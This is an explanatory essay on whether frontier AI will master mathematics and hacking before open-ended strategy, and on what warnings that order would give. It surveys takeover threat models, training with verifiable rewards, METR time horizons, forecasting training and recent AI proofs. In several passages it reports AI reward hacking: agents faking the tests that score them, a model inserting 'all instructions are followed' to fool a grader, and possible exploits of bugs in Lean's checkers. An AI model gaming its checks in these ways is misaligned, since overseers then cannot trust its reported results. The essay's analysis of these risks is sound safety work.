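# Will AI master mathematics and hacking well before open-ended strategy, and what warnings would that order give?

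## The forecast and what it means

AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others, and their pattern of strengths differs from that of humans. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, named this unevenness "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, describes a software engineer who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. The same generation of systems did very well at mathematics and programming.

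Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. One forecast is that they will reach expert and then superhuman level in mathematics and offensive hacking (breaking into computer systems) well before they do in open-ended strategy. Open-ended strategy means choosing and pursuing broad aims over a long time, with unclear feedback and other parties who react. The order matters for safety because a society can recover from a wave of AI hacking and change its rules, but it may not get a second chance against an AI that plans better than its governments do.

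### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this "paradox" by arguing that natural selection has refined perception and movement over an immense time, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so human brains do it badly and machines overtake them without much trouble. Later writers count two parts of strategy, judging other people's motives and setting sensible goals, among the evolutionarily old skills.

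Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used the paradox to guess which economic tasks would be hard to automate with AI. Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, came closer to the present forecast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Lee argues that once one person had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it, so evolution selected weakly for engineering talent and strongly for good long-term judgment.

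The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects this reasoning. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he writes that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out hard. If he is right, the forecast needs other support, such as Lee's argument that engineers can check whether a design works, but checking a long-term decision means waiting years to see how it turned out.

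The forecast also has roots in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* gives them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The list separates strategising from hacking, so an AI could have one without the other, and the guide notes that AI agents might have very different skill profiles. It adds that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to produce the rest, for instance by using strong AI research skills to build its own social skills. This is a reason to doubt that the gap between hacking and strategy would be long.

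*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, splits Bostrom's list in two. They assign hacking, technology research and economic productivity to engineers, scientists and middle managers, and expect AI to surpass people in many such fields. They assign strategising to leaders, and expect AI to have little advantage there. They argue that events become chaotic over long periods and among many actors, so that beyond some point a cleverer planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about machines because it covers only the narrow range of human ability, but it suggests that the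 kind of intelligence these tests measure is not what makes someone a leader.

### Three claims in one sentence

The forecast bundles together claims about order, about length and about warnings, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The most modest claim is that AI will reach a given level of skill in mathematics and hacking before it reaches that level in strategy. Lee sees no strong reason to expect AI to pass people at engineering and at wisdom at exactly the same moment, unless progress comes in one jump. Some security analysts agree about hacking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that most capabilities will emerge less dramatically and less evenly than those in the cyber domain, where whole operations take place online and developers can easily check the relevant skills.

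Even if the forecast has the order right, "well before" could be wrong, because the gap could be only a few months, too short for a legislature to pass a law. The economist Alex Imas, whom Metz interviewed, thinks that "the valleys in the technology are closing", which suggests a short gap. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI strategist may never gain a decisive lead over people who use AI tools, which suggests a long one. Lee's position is compatible with either, because a first AGI with poor strategic sense might build a second one with good strategic sense.

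The remaining claim is that harms from the early abilities will show people the larger danger while they can still act on it. A ten-year gap would not guarantee this, because people might treat each attack as an ordinary crime and fix the security flaw it exploited. Even a short gap might be enough if it included a single shocking event. Replying to Lee, the forum commenter Seth Herd allowed that an early AI might botch a takeover and so alert everyone, but thought this "moderately unlikely".

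### What counts as strategy

The word "strategy" covers activities that differ a great deal in how hard they are for a machine.

The forecast does not cover strategy in games such as chess and Go, where the rules are fixed, the result is indisputable, and a program can practise against itself for as long as its owners pay for the computing. Machines passed the best human players of these games years ago; Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Superhuman play at Go therefore does not refute the forecast.

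Performance is harder to judge in running an organisation than in mathematics or hacking. A firm's accounts show profit and loss, but the figures arrive late, luck distorts them, and staff, customers and competitors respond to what the manager does. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm that AI runs entirely. They doubt that the all-AI firm would win by much, or that a board would follow a plan that nobody could explain in terms of revenue or market share.

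Open-ended strategy means politics, war and gaining power. It has no agreed rules, opponents lie, and the decisive events happen once. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as its example. The plan depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would fall, and if their generals had understood sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. The paper names the cyber realm as the area where an AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin.

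The forecast is about strategy in the world. Organisations matter to it mainly as the nearest thing that researchers can test. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes the target most usefully. Its author is concerned with agents, meaning AI models that run in a loop with tools and take many steps towards a goal on their own, and calls an agent "strategically superhuman" when it beats the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The skills involved include:

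- predicting what individuals and groups will do;
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan as the situation changes.

In the comments on that post, one reader objected that a clever agent on a laptop, with no money, threatens nobody. The author answered that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act. That is a sensible definition of danger, but it combines skill with wealth, and an AI may gain one years before the other. To date the skill alone, it is cleaner to ask whether the AI would do better than human rivals with the same resources. The date also depends on whether those rivals may use AI themselves. Outperforming people with AI advisers, as in Barak and Edelman's comparison, is much harder, so an AI strategist would do it later, if ever.

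### Levels, dates and the gap

Whether AI has "mastered" a field depends on the standard, and at least four standards are in common use.

| Level | Mathematics | Hacking | Open-ended strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Solves what a good graduate student solves | Does the routine work of a professional who tests firms' defences | Runs a small organisation as well as an ordinary manager |
| Top expert | Matches leading researchers | Matches the best human teams against well-defended networks | Matches world-class executives, officers and statesmen |
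| Better than any human | Proves what no mathematician can | Breaks into systems that no human team can | Beats the best groups of humans with equal resources |
| Saturated test | Scores near the maximum on a chosen test | The same | The same |

Bostrom set the bar higher still. His superpowers count as such only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

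For any one level, let T be the date at which AI reaches it in a given field. The gap is then

G = T(strategy) − max[T(mathematics), T(hacking)]

where "max" picks the later of the two dates. A positive G means that strategy came last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes competent at mathematics in year 2, at hacking in year 3 and at strategy in year 5. G is two years. Suppose it reaches top-expert level in mathematics and hacking in year 4 and in strategy in year 11. Now G is seven years, with the same machines and the same history. If no AI ever beats the best human groups at strategy, G at that level has no end. Two people who disagree about "the gap" may simply have different rows of the table in mind.

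The bottom row needs care because saturation depends on the test as much as on the AI. Models could max out an easy business simulation before a hard mathematics exam, which would make G negative even though the real order hadn't changed. Even competence, at the other end of the table, is hard to reach. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capabilities index.

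Using dates avoids a problem that Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability* about nearly all talk of AI progress. AI ability has no scale on which every point means the same amount of improvement, the way every degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so a statement such as "AI is three times better at hacking than at strategy" has no clear meaning. Calculating G requires only a date for each field, though somebody must still judge which strategic feat corresponds to, say, a top mathematician's proof.

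G starts only when AI has reached the level in both mathematics and hacking. If AI reaches it in hacking first, harms from hacking start before G does, which matters for warnings but doesn't show in the formula.

### Time horizon and saturation

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to put dates on these levels. A benchmark is informative only while models fail part of it. It is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates one model from another.

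METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised a measure that can follow models across a much wider range of difficulty. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that took people from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at them, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) became the length of the task. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

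p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. At a ratio of five, o3 would complete tasks of about 22 minutes with 80% reliability, and the same curve implies a little over a one-in-five chance of completing an eight-hour task.

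Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

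People often misread these figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI works by itself, and that it does not carry over to all intellectual work. The tasks behind METR's standard chart come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The best-known chart of AI progress therefore mainly covers the kind of work that the forecast expects AI to master early. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and the results were poor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

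The older task set had meanwhile become saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that varying the analysis changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor moves the date of a milestone by a little over four months, which matters a lot if G is six months but hardly at all if G is five years.

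### Warning shots, fire alarms and the point of no return

*Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, defines the term narrowly as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry about future catastrophes. It adds that many writers use the term more broadly, for any event that increases such concern. In the claim about warnings, the term is used in something close to the broader sense. It means an event short of irreversible catastrophe that gives people reason to act against a larger danger from AI. An AI attack that shut down a few hospitals would qualify, even though it would not be a global catastrophe.

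Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained the stricter idea of a fire alarm in 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, and that an alarm gets them to act because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicts that AI will produce many warning signs but no alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign.

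Yudkowsky's example of an arguable sign is Deep Blue's victory, from which observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. If AI masters mathematics years before strategy, many people will likewise conclude that mathematics was easier for machines than anyone had thought, and the forecast itself gives them grounds to say so. But Yudkowsky was writing about milestones. A cyberattack has victims and costs, and he does not show that people would explain those away as readily as a chess result.

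A warning also has to come in time. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo sets the deadline at the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, even if no AI has visibly taken power yet. In one of his examples, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. In another, AI is good at persuasion and little else, but public debate has decayed so far that no government will take the risk seriously. He adds that people may lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

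Neither example requires an AI that is good at strategy, so the time left to respond could end before G does. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* takes the more hopeful view that AI agents will pose no existential risk until they reach human level in strategy. Lee disagrees, arguing that an AI that could engineer self-replicating machines might take over even if it were no better at strategy than a chatbot.

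## Why tasks with checkable answers improve first

One reason to expect AI to master mathematics and hacking before strategy is how companies train their models. A program can check the results in mathematics and hacking, so a model can practise a vast number of times without a human teacher. This reason is better supported than Moravec's evolutionary argument for the same order, which is weak if Narayanan is right.

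### How a model learns from a check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called this the "de facto new major stage" of training. He wrote that models practising on mathematics and code puzzles learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps.

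*ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop:

1. The training program picks a problem and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not.
4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, so that attempts like the ones that passed become more likely and attempts like the ones that failed become less likely.

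The loop then starts again with another problem. A common version compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

An attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, sets the direction and strength of the adjustment to the model. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. So with a pass-or-fail check, a model has to succeed occasionally before practice can improve it.

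In mathematics, the simplest check is a program that compares the model's answer with a known numerical answer. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) introduces the method with this kind of problem. A model can still reach the right number through bad reasoning, so a stricter check requires a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Lean among the available checks, along with tests for computer code and wins and losses in games.

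Hackers practise on "capture the flag" exercises, in which they break into a vulnerable system and prove it by submitting a string of characters, the flag, hidden inside. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained a model on such exercises, with eight attempts at each of four exercises per training step. The model received a reward of 1.0 for a correct flag. It also received 0.2 for a valid request to use a tool and 0.5 for code that ran without errors, so it could learn from attempts that found no flag. The researchers used only easy exercises because harder ones had made the training worse, perhaps because the model almost never solved them.

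These exercises can be produced quickly in bulk. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) packed 658 of them into containers, which are sealed-off computing environments that a program can start, wipe and restart. Their software set up each exercise in half a second on average, a job that can take an expert an hour. They used a simpler method than the full loop, training models to imitate 486 successful attempts by other, existing models. That alone raised scores on three hacking tests by up to 9.9 percentage points.

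Another way to check a hacking attempt is to see whether it makes the program crash. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, gave a very small model a program with nine planted weaknesses. Without specialised tools, the model named the right line of code for two of them but could not trigger any. It therefore got no credit under the crash check, though a grader who accepted plausible descriptions would have given it some.

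Models can also fool automatic checks. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a flag confirms the result, but nobody checks how the agent got it before the attempt becomes training data. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) adds that an agent which can run commands may edit or fake the test that decides its reward. The paper proposes computing rewards from records the agent cannot write, and testing every task beforehand with honest solutions, which must score 1, and scripted cheats, which must score 0. These precautions take work, but an engineer who finds a loophole in a hacking exercise can close it and rerun the exercise the same day.

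### What one attempt costs

Strategy compares badly with both mathematics and hacking as something to practise.

| | Mathematics | Hacking | Open-ended strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Computing time | Computing time and a simulated target | Money, staff and a real organisation's time |
| Delay of feedback | Seconds for a known answer, longer for a long proof | Minutes to hours | Months to years |
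| Restart from the same point | Always possible | Possible, by resetting the container | Impossible, because the other parties remember and adapt |
| Certainty of the verdict | Very high for a Lean proof, lower for a bare answer | High, apart from shortcuts and faked checks | Low, because luck and other people's choices affect the result |

Suppose a hacking exercise takes ten minutes and a business plan takes a year to show a result. One container can run the exercise 144 times a day, so a company running a thousand containers side by side could make more than 52 million attempts in a year. A thousand firms each testing one business plan would produce only a thousand results in that time, all of them at the end of the year.

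Luck also makes plans harder to judge than proofs. A single check is enough to accept a correct proof. But suppose a good plan succeeds 55% of the time and a poor one 45%. About 200 firms would have to follow each plan before the difference in success rates was twice its standard error, a usual threshold for telling a real effect from chance.

### Karpathy and Wei on what AI will learn

In November 2025, Karpathy's *Verifiability* generalized this kind of comparison. He argues that ordinary software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what somebody can verify. A task suits training if the model can start over, make many attempts, and get an automated reward. He expects AI to progress quickly on such tasks, such as mathematics and code, and possibly surpass the best experts. He puts strategic work among the tasks that lag, where a model has to rely on imitating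 people or on skills that happen to carry over from other training.

Karpathy has since added a second cause, the laboratories' choice of what to train on. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes an April 2026 talk in which he said that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the laboratories put into the training mix. The example is chess, which GPT-4 played far better than GPT-3.5. On this view, AI improves quickly at a checkable task only if a company chooses to train on it. Part of the order therefore reflects business decisions, and companies could change it by spending more on strategy. Dubach reports that Karpathy expects AI to automate everything eventually, and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

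The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, had made a stronger claim in July 2025. Many problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

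- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks quality closely, with little noise;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond pass or fail.

A year-long business plan fails the speed and noise conditions, and a foreign policy often fails the first condition too, because people disagree about what would count as success. Wei's example of a task that is hard to check is a new diet, which takes years to test but only a moment to propose.

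Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed any of the first four conditions. Benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so they cannot show how fast AI would have improved at them. Narayanan made a similar complaint about Moravec's paradox. Wei's law is better treated as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism.

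Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by first writing, for example, an answer key or a thorough set of tests. How long AI's skill at strategy lags behind its skill at mathematics and hacking depends heavily on whether anyone can do this for strategy.

### Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy

Machines beat people at several strategy games long before they could do research mathematics. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, in 2019. Both systems first learned from records of human games and then improved through self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Across 40 online games against people, it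 ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

These results fit the training-based explanation well, since games with fixed rules and a clear winner are ideal for practice. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* models mathematics on chess and Go, and argues that AI will beat humans at any task with clear enough criteria for success.

Cicero is a harder case because no program can check whether a message to an ally was a good one. Meta's researchers instead used records of human games to train it to write messages, while it learned to plan its moves partly through self-play. The game's rules still determined who won. A real foreign minister has no such score and no archive of thousands of near-identical negotiations to learn from. AI may therefore be held back in open-ended strategy more by the lack of a good way to practise than by anything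 about strategy itself. If Karpathy is right, AI could improve quickly at politics by practising in a simulation that resembled the real thing closely enough.

### Hacking as a by-product

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, suggested in spring 2026 that hacking skill might not depend on hacking practice. It sees the skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had just performed about as well in the institute's tests as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the institute concluded that the earlier model's performance was not an isolated case.

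If the institute is right, mathematics, hacking and strategy do not improve independently, and strategy might also improve as a by-product of training in other skills, without being trained directly. The evidence is limited, though, because the institute tested finished models, and test scores don't show what companies trained those models to do. Companies also train coding with automatic checks, and much of hacking is reading and writing code, so hacking is much closer to coding than coalition-building is.

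The main dispute is over how well AI can transfer skills from areas where data are plentiful to areas where they are scarce. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra asks what happens if AI gets better at this transfer.

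Forecasting offers some support for Cotra's possibility. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that in predicting geopolitics and current affairs, the best AI systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The most successful systems in tournaments combined off-the-shelf models with software that gathers relevant information. As far as the writers know, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Judging what governments will do is much closer to strategy than hacking is to coding, although it is only one part of strategy.

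### Training on forecasts

Since 2025 several groups have tried to give models a way to practice strategy. Forecasting is the most developed attempt, because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability".

Waiting for outcomes is the obvious obstacle to training a model to forecast. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Future-as-Label* by using events that had already happened but were too recent for the model to have learned about. They showed the model only news from before a chosen date and asked for the probability p that something would happen. The reward was log p if it did happen and log(1 − p) if it did not. For an event that happened, a forecast of 90% gets a reward of −0.11, 60% gets −0.51 and 10% gets −2.30. Over many questions,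 a forecaster gets the best average reward by giving honest probabilities.

They trained a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 5,120 such questions, then tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Training lowered the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179, and the trained model also beat one seven times its size. But the events were only days to weeks away, so the result is weak evidence about plans that take years.

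In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model search the news for itself and forecast the same event on several dates. Its accuracy on questions from the betting site Polymarket rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The model still did worse than the market's odds, as did every other model in their main comparison.

Their experiments also revealed two problems with the reward. The model did slightly worse when it could keep a notebook from one date to the next. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because they rewarded each forecast separately, so a note earned no reward for helping later. This is a serious weakness for strategy, which depends heavily on early steps whose benefits come later. The second problem came from a routine training step that rescales the rewards within each group. It made the model overconfident but left its accuracy about the same, so a team that tracked only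 accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compete with much larger ones. The researchers left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them. They also warn that newspapers report some events late, which can make a question about the "future" easier than it looks.

A more basic limit of replaying old news in training is that it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Forecasters don't change events, so trainers can reuse the same day's news as often as they like to teach forecasting. Strategists do, so teaching strategy also requires information that no archive contains, such as how a rival would have responded to an offer that was never made.

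### Simulated businesses and AI graders

A simulation can respond to what the model does. *AutoVend* (2026) puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan in cash and 1,372 products to choose from. The agent sets prices and orders stock, and its score is the firm's net assets at the end. *EcoGym* (2026) includes a similar shop, scored on net worth. Both are tests, so they show that a program can score a small business automatically, but not whether practice in one would make a model better at running a real firm.

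A simulation avoids the cost and delay of a real trial, and it can be restarted. But it may be inaccurate, because it contains only the reactions that somebody built into it. *AutoVend* bases customer demand on real operating data. *EcoGym* used AI models to generate its hidden market rules, such as how strongly customers respond to prices. An agent that trained there for long enough could become expert at those made-up rules, and its final balance would not distinguish that from skill in a real market.

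The remaining approach replaces the automatic check with an AI grader that scores answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics as training rewards and reported better results on rubric-based tests and on tasks with checkable answers. In the usual version, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria weighted 5 and 3 but misses one weighted 2 gets a reward of 0.8. Anyone can write a rubric for a business plan or a negotiating position, so this method extends to strategy more easily than the others.

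Models learn to exploit the grader, sometimes crudely. During early training runs for *AdvancedIF* (2025), the model added phrases such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers to get a higher score. The researchers stopped this by adding criteria that told the grader to look for such phrases.

Other failures are harder to fix. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger AI judges mark the answers again. With a weak training grader, the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. A common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that the training grader's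 marks and a stronger judge's marks diverged.

Even the strong grader did not solve the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the answers from before training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An expert can at least show that a medical answer is wrong, but a grader has much less evidence for judging a ten-year plan. Training against that grader could produce plans that read well and fail.

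## Mathematics: from contest problems to famous open ones

Mathematics has the most reliable automatic check of the three fields. In 16 months, AI went from solving most of a school contest to proving the most famous open conjecture in the subject.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems over two days. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). The Olympiad can no longer measure progress among the best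 AI systems, and a high score is weak evidence of research ability because somebody already knows a short solution to every problem.

A language model first solved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found an arrangement of points with more such pairs than this limit allows, so mathematicians could check the disproof by following the construction and counting the pairs.

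The next milestone concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow must stay smooth forever. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger one, with a version in the proof language Lean. They proved that a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even without an outside force.

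On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found by working with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeros' positions control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, experts certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

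Two results about the limits of computation followed within four days. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas become enormous on larger grids, but the determinant has a shortcut. The theorem rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent by showing that the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the answer the year's most important result in the field so far in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

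On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and the proof puts the best possible method at about n^2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, that means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors that can make such methods slow in practice. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have re-proved it. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

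On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which the conjecture ruled out. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. The accompanying manuscripts also argue that infinitely many exist.

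Few people expected this pace. Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### What the computer checks

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London poses four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

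A computer cannot settle the first question alone. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. It compiles, but whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. The more dangerous mistake is a definition that makes a hard theorem trivial, because Lean would then accept a correct proof of a statement that isn't the intended theorem.

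The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where specialists had examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks: all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and independently written checking programs accepted the proof.

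The fourth question had become urgent during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs, including several in Lean's checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, much as agents can fake the tests that decide their rewards in training. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. An error in the Riemann proof would now have to get past all of these programs.

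Checks on written papers are weaker. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes does not match the written one. A theorem can therefore be true and certified as true while its written explanation is wrong.

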